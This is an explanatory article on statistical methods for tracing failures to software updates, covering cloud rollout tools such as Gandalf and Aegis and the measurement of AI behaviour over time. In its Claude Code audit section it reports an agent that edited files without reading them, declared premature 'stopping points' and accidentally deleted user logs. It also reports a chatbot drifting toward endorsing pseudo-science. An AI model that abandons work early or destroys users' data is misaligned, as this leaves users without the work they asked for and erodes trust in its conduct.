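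After an alarm, Praxium uses traces to draw a graph of which services call which. It then considers only installations in the affected service and in services upstream or downstream of it. If the payment service is slow, for example, a new package in the database it calls remains a candidate, but one in an unconnected recommendation service does not. This saves computing time and rules out some installations that only coincided with the problem.

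The filter can also remove the harmful update if the graph is incomplete. Operators of large systems often keep only a sample of their traces, such as 1%, so the graph may lack a rare call between two services. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the millions of traces that remain in a very large system to be enough.

Praxium then runs CausalImpact once for each remaining installation, using the time of that installation as the boundary between the pre-period and the post-period. Each run produces a p and an average effect. The selection rule has two parts:

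1. Keep the installations for which p is below 0.01.
2. Of these, return the one with the largest average effect.

When installations are close together, the choice depends mostly on the second part of the rule, because a harmless installation shortly before the damage may also have a p below 0.01. The rule works only if the harmful installation has a larger average effect than those near it.

### Nine correct answers out of nine

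Kumar and colleagues tested Praxium on Social Network, a benchmark application that imitates a social media site, while a program sent it steady background requests. They added faults to PyYAML, a widely used Python package. Depending on the version, the altered package overloaded the processor, filled the disk, used more and more memory or flooded the network with requests.

Each trial of the selection rule involved five installations in one running copy of a service, and only one of the five contained a fault. The installations were 10, 5 or 2 minutes apart, with three trials at each spacing. Praxium picked the faulty installation in all nine trials. Random guessing would get all nine right about once in two million attempts, so the rule clearly uses information in the data.

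Praxium was right in all nine trials, but nine trials are too few to show that it is reliable. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 66% to 100%. Each spacing had only three trials, and three successes out of three give an interval of about 29% to 100%. That is too wide to show whether installations two minutes apart are harder to separate than installations ten minutes apart.

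Three more trials tested the rule together with the service graph. Kumar and colleagues overloaded a randomly chosen part of the application and made new installations in several services, some of them unconnected to the problem. Praxium built the correct graph and found the right installation in all three trials, so the interval for its success rate is again about 29% to 100%.

It is also unclear how much CausalImpact contributed. Kumar and colleagues describe a naive alternative, reporting the most recent installation before the anomaly, but do not give its success rate in these trials. A slightly better simple rule would be to find when the measurements changed and choose the last installation before then. For a fault that takes effect immediately after installation, that rule might have done as well as CausalImpact.

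Such a comparison is worth asking for. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote a simple program that looks for the faulty service in an application by counting unusual measurements and error messages and picking the service with the most. On several public benchmarks, it matched or beat advanced methods. In one set of 90 failures on Train Ticket, its first choice was right 80% of the time, against 67% for BARO, an advanced method. The program did well mainly because the faulty service usually had the most obvious symptoms.

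They then built a harder benchmark, also on Train Ticket. They injected 9,152 faults and kept 1,430 failures in which users would have noticed a problem. Eleven advanced methods ranked the right service first in only 21% of cases on average, and the best did so in 37%. Praxium was not among them, and choosing between five known installations is easier than searching a whole application. But the results are a reason not to assume that a perfect score on injected faults will carry over to real incidents. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that it will, and they say that their controlled faults do not reflect the variety, timing and overlap of real ones.

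They also state how far apart installations must be to be told apart. Their monitoring software collected measurements every 30 seconds, so two installations within the same 30 seconds would probably be indistinguishable. Installations two minutes apart had only about four measurements between them. More frequent measurements would lower the limit for a computer system. The appliance maker gets one figure a day from its reviewers, so the limit for its chatbot is a day.

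### When the largest effect belongs to the wrong installation

Each of the nine trials had exactly one harmful installation. A calculation without noise shows how the rule behaves in that case and in some others. Suppose a service's latency is 100 milliseconds at the start of an hour, and engineers make installations at minutes 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The forecast for each installation is the average latency from the start of the hour up to that point. The estimated effect is the average latency from then until the end of the hour, minus the forecast. Suppose also that all five installations pass the test on p, so the rule chooses among them by the size of the effect.

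In the simplest case, the installation at minute 30 raises latency from 100 to 150 milliseconds, where it stays. Latency averages 100 before that installation and 150 after it, an estimated effect of 50. After the installation at minute 20, latency is 100 for 10 minutes and 150 for 30, which averages 137.5, so the effect is 37.5. After the one at minute 40, latency is 150 throughout, but the forecast is 112.5 because it includes 10 minutes at the higher level, so the effect is again 37.5. The first and last installations each have an estimated effect of 30, so the rule correctly selects minute 30.

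This holds for any single, lasting jump. If latency jumps by h at minute s of a period lasting T minutes, the estimated effect for an installation at minute c is

h × (T − s) / (T − c)  if c is before s

h × s / c  if c is after s

Both expressions are largest when c equals s. The further an innocent installation is from the jump, the smaller its effect.

Now suppose two installations are harmful. The one at minute 20 adds 30 milliseconds and the one at minute 40 adds another 30, so latency goes from 100 to 130 to 160. In a third case, only the installation at minute 20 is harmful, but its effect builds up gradually. Latency rises evenly from 100 at minute 20 to 150 at minute 40 and then stays there, as it might if a package slowly used up the available memory. The estimated effects in milliseconds are:

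| What happened | Minute 10 | Minute 20 | Minute 30 | Minute 40 | Minute 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 50 at minute 30 | 30 | 37.5 | **50** | 37.5 | 30 |
| Jumps of 30 at minutes 20 and 40 | 36 | **45** | 40 | **45** | 36 |
| Gradual rise of 50 from minute 20 to 40 | 30 | 37.5 | **41.7** | 37.5 | 30 |

The two harmful installations, at minutes 20 and 40, tie with estimated effects of 45 milliseconds each. Any rule that returns a single answer misses one of them, and removing the other still leaves latency at 130 milliseconds. An engineer could then run the analysis again, but only if they realised that a harmful installation remained. The harmless installation at minute 30 has an estimated effect of 40 milliseconds, larger than the true effect of either harmful one, because its forecast misses the second jump and only partly reflects the first.

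Because latency rises gradually, the rule selects the wrong installation. Latency is already climbing when the harmless installation takes place at minute 30, but it was at 100 milliseconds for most of the preceding half hour, so the forecast is only about 104. The average afterwards is about 146. The difference of 41.7 is greater than the 37.5 for the harmful installation, so the rule selects the harmless one.

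The rule can also select an installation when none is harmful. If a surge of traffic raises latency from 100 to 150 at minute 33 and keeps it there, the formula gives 45 for minute 30 and about 41 for minute 40, so the rule picks minute 30. A low p does not rule this out, because latency did depart from the forecast. The trials that always included a harmful installation could not measure how often this happens.

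### Forecasts that adapt

The average of all earlier values is a slow forecast, because it gives as much weight to the start of the hour as to the last minute. At the other extreme, an analyst could use the last value before each installation and assume that latency would have stayed there. The estimated effects then become:

| What happened | Minute 10 | Minute 20 | Minute 30 | Minute 40 | Minute 50 |
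|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 50 at minute 30 | 30 | 37.5 | **50** | 0 | 0 |
| Jumps of 30 at minutes 20 and 40 | 36 | **45** | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Gradual rise of 50 from minute 20 to 40 | 30 | **37.5** | 20.8 | 0 | 0 |

Installations after the damage is complete now have an estimated effect of zero, because the forecast already reflects the damage. The rule also gives the right answer for the gradual rise, since the forecast at minute 30 starts from 125 milliseconds instead of 104. With two harmful installations there is no longer a tie, but the rule still returns only one of them, the one at minute 20. Its estimated effect of 45 includes part of the damage from the installation at minute 40.

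CausalImpact's default model lies between these extremes because its underlying level can drift. How quickly the forecast adapts depends on the data and on the drift setting. For the gradual rise, the rule selects the right installation only once the forecast at minute 30 has moved just over a fifth of the way from the average to the last value. On data like these, Praxium could return a different installation depending on whether it uses the default drift setting or the larger one in CausalImpact's guide.

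A model with a slope as well as a level may adapt too much. At minute 30 of the gradual rise, latency is 125 milliseconds and increasing by 2.5 a minute. If the model extends this trend, its forecast for the rest of the hour averages 162.5 milliseconds. The observed average is about 146, so the harmless installation at minute 30 appears to have reduced latency by nearly 17 milliseconds. The one at minute 40 appears to have reduced it by 25. The rule would still select minute 20, but an engineer who read the other results might wrongly conclude that the two later installations had made the service faster.

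Another approach is to estimate all the effects together. *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models* (Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson, 2021), a guide to evaluating health policies, recommends explicitly modelling other known interventions when they distort a series. Here, that could mean a single regression with a separate jump for each installation. Without noise, this is the same as comparing each ten-minute stretch with the one before it. In the case with two harmful installations, it gives effects of 0, 30, 0, 30 and 0, which correctly identifies both and the exact damage from each.

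The same regression gives the wrong answer for the gradual rise. The six stretches of the hour average 100, 100, 112.5, 137.5, 150 and 150 milliseconds, so the estimated jumps are 0, 12.5, 25, 12.5 and 0, and the largest is at the harmless installation at minute 30. Schaffer and colleagues distinguish between a lasting jump, a temporary spike and a ramp, in which the effect keeps growing, and recommend deciding which to expect before looking at the results. An engineer who knew that the package installed at minute 20 could leak memory might include a gradual effect for it and get the right answer. With only a list of five package names and times, they would have little basis for that choice.

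## How large clouds use staggered rollouts to find the guilty change

Praxium can't tell apart two packages that arrive within the same half minute, but operators of large clouds often can because they rarely install anything everywhere at once. In Azure, more than 20% of rollouts take over 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, and an update passes through test environments and lightly used regions before it reaches the busiest regions. During a rollout, some machines run the new version while others still run the old one. If the update is at fault, failures should appear on the first machines to receive it, then on others as they receive it.

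For example, an operator might start two updates at noon, one on its machines in Paris and one on its machines in Tokyo. If the total number of failures rises at 12:05, the timing fits both updates. But if all the failures are in Paris, the Tokyo update is unlikely to be the cause.

### Difference-in-differences

The simplest way to measure an effect from such a comparison is called difference-in-differences. An analyst takes the change in the group with the update and subtracts the change over the same period in a group without it:

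effect = (updated group after − updated group before) − (other group after − other group before)

Here is an invented example, in failed requests per 10,000:

| | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with the update | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Servers without the update | 25 | 35 | 10 |

Failures per 10,000 requests rose by 30 on the updated servers and by 10 on the others, so the estimated effect of the update is 20 extra failures. A before-and-after comparison of the updated servers alone would give 30, which includes the rise of 10 that affected all the servers, perhaps because of a busy afternoon. Comparing the two groups only after the update would give 15, because the updated servers had 5 fewer failures to begin with.

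The calculation assumes that without the update both groups would have changed by the same amount. It resembles a simple form of CausalImpact, with one control series and a coefficient fixed at 1. The assumption also depends on whether change is measured as a count or a percentage. Failures on the other servers rose by 10, or 40%. If busy afternoons increase failures by a percentage rather than a fixed number, the updated servers would have reached 28 without the update, so the update added 22.

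Engineers at Baidu used this method in a tool called FUNNEL. *Rapid and Robust Impact Assessment of Software Changes in Large Internet-based Services* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2015) reports that Baidu made more than 10,000 software changes a day. For each one, FUNNEL lists the measurements that the change could affect and looks for lasting jumps or ramps in them. It then applies difference-in-differences, comparing the servers that received the change with servers that do the same job but did not receive it. When a change goes to every server at once, there are no unchanged servers to compare, so FUNNEL uses the same hours on earlier days. This removes daily cycles, but not the effect of an unusual event on the day of the change.

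In regular use, FUNNEL assessed 24,119 changes and found an effect from 268 of them, about one in 90. Its precision, the share of its positive findings that were right, was 98.21%. In one case it detected a faulty upgrade to an advertising system in 10 minutes, while operators who could not see its results took an hour and a half, even with customer complaints to help them. In *FUNNEL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) also report an accuracy above 99.7% on historical data. Accuracy includes every measurement that the tool correctly leaves unflagged, so it can be very high when most measurements don't move.

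FUNNEL assesses one change at a time and doesn't try to separate several changes to the same server.

### How Gandalf chooses among rollouts

Microsoft's Gandalf has to identify the harmful change among many, since Azure has hundreds of rollouts a day. It first sorts error messages into types of fault. For each type, it uses the previous 30 days of data to forecast the hourly number of faults, and flags any hour whose count differs from the forecast by more than four standard deviations.

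Next, Gandalf compares the timing of the faults with the timing of each update on the same machine. A fault counts as a vote for every update that arrived on that machine before it and as a veto against every update that arrived after it. Gandalf adds up the votes and vetoes across all machines and calculates

time score = sum over i of wᵢ × log((Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1))

Pᵢ is the number of votes in one of four periods: the first hour after the update, the first 24 hours, the first 72 hours, and the entire time since the update. The weights wᵢ for these periods are 8, 4, 2 and 1, because an update is more likely to have caused a fault that occurs soon after it. B is the number of vetoes from the 72 hours before the update. A period counts only if its votes outnumber the vetoes.

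Suppose a networking update reaches a group of machines on Monday morning, and a disk driver reaches the same machines on Tuesday morning. One type of fault occurs 4 times on Sunday, 40 times within an hour of the networking update and 20 times on Wednesday. For the networking update, B is 4 and the votes in the four periods are 40, 40, 60 and 60. With natural logarithms its score is

(8 + 4) × log(37/5) + (2 + 1) × log(57/5) ≈ 31

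The driver has at most 20 votes against 44 vetoes, so it gets no score.

Timing is much less use against an update that went out together with the guilty one. If a third update had arrived on Monday morning on only half of these machines, with half of the faults, its score would be about 29. Gandalf therefore also calculates

place score = faulty machines that received the update / all faulty machines

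The third update has a place score of 0.5. Li and colleagues set the minimum at 0.8 in their evaluation, so Gandalf would discard this update. Gandalf then reduces the scores of older rollouts and selects the remaining update with the highest time score. Without this reduction, a familiar fault, such as a timeout, could lead Gandalf to keep selecting an old update whose bug engineers had already fixed.

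Adding the comparison across places raised Gandalf's precision by 77%, while removing the vetoes lowered precision by only 8.7%. But the comparison works best while the rollout is incomplete. Once an update is on 95% of machines, it will have a place score of about 0.95 for almost any fault, including faults it did not cause.

In the last step, a statistical classifier decides whether to stop the rollout, based on how many machines, clusters and customers the fault has affected. It is trained on past rollouts and the responsible teams' verdicts on them. Gandalf runs a quick analysis every five minutes, using faults from the hour before and after each update, and a slower one every hour that covers 30 days to catch late faults. If the decision is "no-go", the deployment software stops the rollout and the team receives the evidence.

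### Gandalf's record

Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on the servers that host customers' virtual machines, with 92.4% precision. Li and colleagues also report 100% recall, but they count a bad rollout as missed only if it caused a high-impact outage, so the figure doesn't cover smaller faults that Gandalf missed.

The Gandalf paper reports separate results for the control plane, the services that create, change and delete virtual machines. Gandalf raised 39 alarms there, 2 of them false, and missed 2 bad rollouts. Its precision was therefore 37/39, or 94.9%. By the usual definition its recall was also 37/39, but the paper gives 99.8%. That figure matches the share of all roughly 1,200 deployments, most of them harmless, in which Gandalf did not miss a fault.

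One case shows why it helps to track an update from region to region. While a control-plane update was in an early group of regions, failures appeared in a different component. Gandalf issued a no-go decision, but the team thought the failures were unrelated and bypassed it. The same failures then appeared when the update reached the next group of regions. This time the team investigated properly and found that its update was the cause.

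Gandalf can still select the wrong update if the damage appears late. In another case, a faulty update deleted a folder, which did no immediate harm. Failures began only when a customer installed an operating system update that used the folder, and Gandalf attributed them to the customer's update.

### Aegis: fewer places and more prior knowledge

Gandalf can compare millions of machines when an update goes out machine by machine. But control-plane services often change a whole region at a time, and Azure has only about 50 public regions. A fault in one service also tends to appear as failed requests in another. *Aegis*, by Yan, Hsieh and colleagues, describes a later Microsoft system for these conditions. It uses engineers' knowledge of how the services fit together to make up for some of the missing comparisons.

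For each unusual rise in failures after an update, Aegis multiplies three numbers. The first is the size of the rise in standard deviations of the earlier data, reduced as time passes. The second is the fraction of similar faults across all locations in a two-week window that were smaller. The third is a weight for whether the updated service could plausibly cause that kind of failure: 10 if it is relevant, 0.01 if it is irrelevant and 1 by default. For example, the service that publishes disk images plays no part in deleting virtual machines, so it should get the low weight when deletions fail.

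If failures are 8 standard deviations above normal six hours after an update, Aegis halves the 8 to 4 to account for the delay. If the rise is larger than 95% of similar faults elsewhere, it multiplies the 4 by 0.95 to get 3.8. It then multiplies by 10 for a relevant service, giving a score of 38, or by 0.01 for an irrelevant one, giving 0.038. Aegis adds up the scores for each update in each location, then compares locations that received the same version. A harmless version has scores near zero almost everywhere, while a bad one has some very high scores, even if the bug appears only in regions with a particular setting.

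Before raising an alarm, Aegis also checks for known explanations, such as a planned emergency drill, and for records showing that the failure began in another service.

Yan and colleagues tested Aegis on more than 60 versions of three services, which Azure had rolled out in over 700 deployments between January and March 2022. Precision and recall were both about 80%. Removing the final checks reduced precision by 28.6%. Removing the knowledge weights reduced it by 37.5% and almost halved recall.

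These percentages may come from very few bad versions. They would be consistent with four correct alarms, one false alarm and one miss, plus two more false alarms without the final checks. If the counts were that small, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 28% to 99%. Aegis missed bugs because they showed up in measurements it wasn't monitoring in the experiment, so better statistical methods would not have caught them.

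### Estimating the damage a rollout would have done

After finding a bad update, Aegis estimates how much harm the update would have caused had the rollout continued. It does this by projecting the update's effect onto regions that never received it.

It can't simply multiply their failure rates. If an update raises failures from 1% to 10% in one region, multiplying by ten would give a region that already has 20% failures a rate of 200%. Aegis instead works with log-odds:

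X = log(failure rate / (1 − failure rate))

Aegis measures the increase in the log-odds of failure where the update is running, adds that increase to the log-odds in each remaining region, and converts the result back to a failure rate. For example, a rise from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds of failure by 11. The same multiplier would take a region from 2% to about 18%, or from 20% to about 73%. Aegis gets a range by repeating the calculation with low and high values from the regions that received the update.

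In January 2022 a networking release went out with a file missing. In the early test region that received it, failures in creating groups of virtual machines rose 148-fold. Aegis projected a 158- to 169-fold rise in other regions. The team rolled the release back, so nobody can check the projection. The range also looks narrow for a forecast about ordinary regions based on a test region.

Aegis's measure of the original increase also has a weakness. It only subtracts the failure rate before the update from the rate afterwards, so if a wider network problem began at the same time, Aegis would count that as part of the damage and project it onto everyone else. Difference-in-differences would remove the network problem's effect by also subtracting any change in the regions that had not received the update.

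### Tracing a regression to a piece of code

*Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports that thousands of changes can be under way at once at Meta. Comparing machines can't separate changes that arrive together in one release, so Meta's FBDetect measures individual subroutines, or named blocks of code, within the program. It samples which subroutines are running across the company's servers and uses the samples to estimate each one's share of processor time.

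This makes small regressions (losses of performance) easier to see. A rise of 0.005 percentage points is tiny relative to a whole service's processor use, but if it comes from a subroutine that normally accounts for 0.1%, that subroutine's use has risen by 5%. This also provides evidence about the cause. In an example from *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a subroutine's share rises from 9% to 14%. If samples involving code altered by one change account for four of those five points, FBDetect attributes 80% of the regression to that change. It combines this figure with the timing and any similarity between the change's description and the details of the regression.

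In one month, FBDetect reported 217 regressions on a large Meta platform. It suggested causes for 75 of them, and in 71 of those cases the true cause was among its first three suggestions. Developers found causes for only six of the other 142. They explicitly judged 70 of the 217 reports, 49 as real and 21 as false.

Yoon and colleagues separately examined 61 real regressions that FBDetect failed to explain. In 28 of them, no single change dominated, usually because a new feature consisted of many changes that each used some extra computing power. Another 11 came from changes that FBDetect had no record of. A better ranking method would not have helped with either group.

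A shortlist is often a more realistic goal than a single answer. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, searches thousands of candidate changes with a ranking method and then an AI agent. *MagmaScope* reports that, across 55 emergency incidents, the guilty change was among the top five candidates 74.7% of the time and among the top ten 89.8%.

### What an AI provider can compare

The cloud systems have many units to compare, different start times, frequent repeats, and automatically logged outcomes, all of which a single outcome series lacks. An AI provider has some of these, depending on what it is changing.

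| Change | Many units | Different start times | Frequent repeats | Automatic outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure update | Yes, up to millions of machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, such as crashes |
| Client release | Yes, every installed copy | Yes, as users update | Often | Crashes, but not harmful replies |
| System prompt | Only if the provider divides its users | Only if it stages the edit | Often | Not for harmful replies |
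| Model | Only if it runs both versions | Only if it stages the update | Seldom | Not for harmful replies |

A client release, a new version of the app or command-line program on the user's device, most resembles the Azure case. People install it on different days, so the provider can compare those who have it with those who don't. But the first people to update may differ from the rest. freeCodeCamp's *Why A/B Testing Breaks in AI Rollouts and How to Fix It* warns that the most active users tend to adopt AI features first, while less engaged ones may wait for months. Difference-in-differences removes a constant gap between the groups, but not a gap that would have widened without the update. The provider could avoid this problem by choosing the first recipients at random, as in the "controlled rollout" that *Safe Velocity* (2020) describes for Microsoft's Office apps.

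If all of a provider's servers start using an edited prompt at noon, they are effectively one unit with one start time, even if there are thousands of them. Comparing them with each other would help find a faulty chip or a bad installation of the serving software, but not a bad prompt. To test the prompt, the provider has to keep the old text for some of its users. Otherwise, it can only compare with earlier days, as FUNNEL does.

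A provider can divide users between two models in the same way, but it needs enough chips to run both. It also has far fewer rollouts to test its method on. Its designers could check Gandalf against some 1,200 control-plane deployments within a year, while a company that updates its model six times a year would need 200 years to collect as many.

Replies are hard to judge for all three kinds of change. The appliance maker's reviewers read 2,000 a day. If the company spread those evenly over 50 regions, reviewers would read 40 from each, and at a normal harm rate of 0.5% they would find about one harmful reply per region every five days. Two groups of 1,000 replies would work better. If a change raised the harm rate to 2.5% in one group, reviewers would find about 25 harmful replies a day there and 5 in the other.

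## Measuring AI behaviour over time when updates and harms are rare

The appliance maker's reviewers can compare two groups of 1,000 replies because harm is common in that example, at 0.5% or more. Some of the worst harms from AI products occur only once in many thousands of replies. The comparison also assumes that "harmful" means the same thing before and after the change, but measures of AI behaviour depend on who judges the replies, what people ask and which users complain.

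### Turning behaviour into an outcome series

The most direct measure is a random sample of real replies that people grade every day or week. Its main weakness is that the graders change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Between March and August 2026, reviewers graded 2,611 of its interviews against a checklist of problems such as slow responses and frozen video. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a second joined and took about half of each batch. The second reviewer was stricter, scoring interviews from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower. From early May to August, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations, but the rise was 0.48 after Zhang and Esposito removed the difference between the reviewers. They could do this only because both reviewers had graded interviews from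 the same batches.

An AI judge can grade far more replies, but a new version of the judge is in effect a new reviewer. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average score shifted between the older and newer model in all five pairs studied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, so a school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between terms would think its students had become much worse at writing.

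The remedy is to keep a fixed set of "anchor" essays and grade them with both versions of the judge. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 anchors were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the smallest shift, of 19 points, needed about 100. A company should grade its anchors in advance because it may lose access to the old judge, as happened when one provider withdrew a model partway through the study. For a judge of harmful replies, the anchors should include known harmful replies and borderline harmless ones, since two versions would probably agree about 20 ordinary replies.

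Another approach is to ask the product the same questions repeatedly, so that changes in what users ask cannot affect the result. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran fixed public tests on models from many companies for at most a few dollars per model. Repeated questions can also reveal when behaviour changed. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found sudden, lasting shifts in models' answers during the campaign. One shift in GPT-4o's answers coincided with OpenAI's move to a newer version in early October, but others had no known explanation.

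Fixed tests can miss what users encounter. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly gave xAI's Grok 4 the same prompt and scored the responses, with high scores for endorsing ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the website, the average score rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks in autumn 2025, with no documented change of version. Through the API, the connection that programmers use, it stayed at about 25, so testing only the API would have missed the change. In early 2026, Anthropic's own tests also failed at first to reproduce the faults that Claude Code users were reporting. A checklist can also leave out what goes wrong. When a pre-release version of the interview agent deteriorated, its reviewer's overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the checklist scores barely changed.

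Users' ratings and complaints come from real use, but only from the users who choose to respond. Ratings are a doubtful measure of harm in particular, because someone may like a reply that encourages a delusion. For complaints, Zhang and Esposito use a simple equation, which in words is

complaints = sessions × failure rate × share of failures that users report + noise

If users normally report 1% of failures, and a news story about declining quality prompts them to report 2%, complaints double even though the product has not changed. Fortune (2026) covered the complaints about Claude on 14 April, so later complaints may partly reflect the publicity. Before such coverage, a real decline can be missed. Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

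A control series can help here too. The interview company's users filed tickets about interviews and about technical problems through the same system, and the interview tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to the technical ones. This comparison removes the effect of a general change in users' readiness to complain, but it would not remove the effect of bad publicity about the interviews alone.

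### The audit of Claude Code logs

Researchers can measure an AI agent's behaviour from logs of its actions, without a judge or a volunteer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, records every file it reads or edits. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit of such records that Stella Laurenzo published on GitHub in April 2026. The programmer Ben Vanik posted the text under his username, benvanik (2026), as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, and explained that Claude had produced it from his data.

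The audit covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. They contain 234,760 tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file, and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning. Several measures changed sharply:

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
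| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits files without reading them is likely to make mistakes, and the rise in interruptions suggests that it did. This is good evidence that something changed in these projects, but much weaker evidence of when or why it changed.

One reason is that the baseline covers only two weeks, because Claude had accidentally deleted most of the January logs. Behaviour was already changing during those weeks. Files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the first, incomplete week to 6.3 and then 5.2. The percentages in the table also imply that the baseline contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the final period.

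The work also changed. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. By early March the user was running five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. Dividing by the number of tool calls corrects for the amount of work but not the kind of work. An agent starting a new project may have fewer files to read than an agent repairing an old one.

The audit blamed a reduction in the model's reasoning, noting that the reasoning disappeared from the logs between 5 and 12 March, just as quality seemed to collapse. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the setting responsible only hid the reasoning from view and did not shorten it. If so, the March change was partly a change in what the logs recorded. The audit had also estimated that reasoning was already 67% shorter by late February. Cherny said that two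 other changes, on 9 February and 3 March, could have affected this. The 9 February change falls inside the baseline period.

The most striking figure comes from a script that searched for phrases such as "good stopping point" and forced the agent to continue when it found one. The script recorded 173 matches after 8 March and none before. But the user had added each phrase only after a specific incident, so the script could not have caught earlier uses of it. Running the final list of phrases over all the old transcripts would give a fair comparison. The audit's figures are also inconsistent, since the daily counts add up to 176 and the categories to 149.

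Anthropic later traced users' complaints to a lower default reasoning level, a caching bug and a prompt edit. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account matches the symptoms in the audit but doesn't confirm every claim.

### No published example of the full method

No published study appears to have used CausalImpact to attribute a change in a deployed language model's behaviour to an update. The same seems true of interrupted time series, which compares the level and slope of a series before and after a date, and of synthetic control, which builds the counterfactual from a weighted average of unaffected groups. Companies may do such analyses privately, since they hold the data.

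Researchers have applied all three methods to people's behaviour around AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) used CausalImpact to estimate that Microsoft engineers who adopted coding agents completed 24% more code changes. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used an interrupted time series to study how the release of GPT-5 affected posts in an online community about AI companions. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) used synthetic control to study the words people say aloud. All three studies measured what people did, so the researchers did not have to judge whether a model's reply was good or bad.

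A freeCodeCamp tutorial applies synthetic control to a model upgrade in simulated data. The upgrade raises the share of completed tasks by 5 percentage points, but synthetic control estimates 8.3, with a 95% interval that starts at 5.1 and so narrowly excludes the true value. A simple before-and-after comparison happens to give about 5. One simulated example is little evidence about which method is better in general, but it shows that synthetic control can do worse than the simpler comparison on a given dataset.

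Zhang and Esposito's study is the closest real case. They model the interview agent's quality as a hidden level that drifts, as CausalImpact does by default, and compare the two batches before each update with the two after it. They do not forecast a counterfactual, and they report that the differences coincided with the updates, not that the updates caused them.

### Why counts near zero need a different model

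CausalImpact treats measurement noise as Gaussian, meaning it follows a bell curve. This assumption works well for a count that averages 50 a day, but badly for one that averages 1. If harmful replies occur independently at a steady rate, their daily count has a Poisson distribution. With an average of 1 a day, 37% of days will have no harmful replies, 37% will have one, 18% will have two and 8% will have three or more.

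A bell curve with the same average and spread as the daily counts puts 95% of days between −0.96 and 2.96. The lower limit is impossible because a count can't be negative. An analyst who investigates every day above 2.96 would expect about nine false alarms a year, or 2.5% of days, but the count would reach three or more on about 29 days a year even with no change in the product.

Days without any harm cause another problem. The last batch of interviews in Zhang and Esposito's study had only 35 recordings and no critical failures, so the company's own summary showed a rate of 0%. The study's smoothed estimate for the previous batch was 2.5%, and at that rate 35 recordings would contain no failures 41% of the time. The usual Gaussian formula calculates uncertainty from the observed rate, so it gives zero uncertainty when that rate is zero. Zhang and Esposito set a minimum uncertainty to prevent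 this. An interval designed for counts would run from 0% to about 10% for this batch.

A better model for daily data describes the counts directly:

yₜ ~ Poisson(Nₜ × λₜ)

log λₜ = μₜ + βxₜ + δDₜ

Here yₜ is the number of harmful replies on day t, Nₜ is the number of replies graded and λₜ is the underlying rate of harmful replies. As in CausalImpact, μₜ is a drifting level and xₜ is a control series. Dₜ is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. The logarithm keeps the rate above zero and means that the change multiplies the rate by e^δ, so a δ of 0.69 doubles it. The model also adjusts for the number of replies graded, so grading twice as many in a day does not by itself double the estimated rate.

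The Poisson model assumes that harmful replies occur independently. If one conversation produces several, or one user repeatedly tries the same trick, the count varies more than the model predicts. A negative binomial model is safer in these cases because it has an extra parameter for this variation. Over several weeks, the total count becomes large enough for a bell curve to approximate its distribution reasonably well, so the choice of model matters most in the first days after a change.

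### How long it takes to detect a doubling

Suppose that an update doubles the rate of a serious harm from 1 to 2 per 100,000 replies, and that the company grades 100,000 replies a day. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing changed. The square root of a Poisson count has a variance of about one quarter, whatever the average, which gives a convenient formula:

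days on each side ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (2 × (√λ₂ − √λ₁)²)

λ₁ and λ₂ are the average daily counts before and after. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With daily counts of 1 and 2, the answer is 7.84 / (2 × 0.17), or about 23 days. The company therefore needs 23 days of data before the update and 23 days after it, in which it would expect 23 and 46 harmful replies among 4.6 million graded ones.

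A long and stable history would help, but even if the company knew the old rate exactly, it would still need about 11 days of data after the update. Meanwhile, a product that sends 10 million replies a day would produce about 2,300 extra harmful ones in 23 days.

The waiting time grows when harmful replies cluster or when fewer replies are graded. If harmful replies always came in pairs from the same conversation, there would be half as many separate incidents, and the company would need 46 days on each side. At the appliance maker's 2,000 graded replies a day, the wait would be more than three years.

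People can hardly grade 100,000 replies a day, so the company would need an AI judge. The judge in the earlier example catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. That means about 1,000 false flags a day, a number that chance alone would move by about 30 from one day to the next, while the update adds less than one flag a day. By the same formula, detecting the update would take about 53 years of data on each side of it. If people checked the 1,000 or so replies flagged each day and removed the false ones, the time would fall to about 25 days, provided the judge kept catching the same share of harmful replies after the update.

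### Estimating rare behaviour without waiting for it

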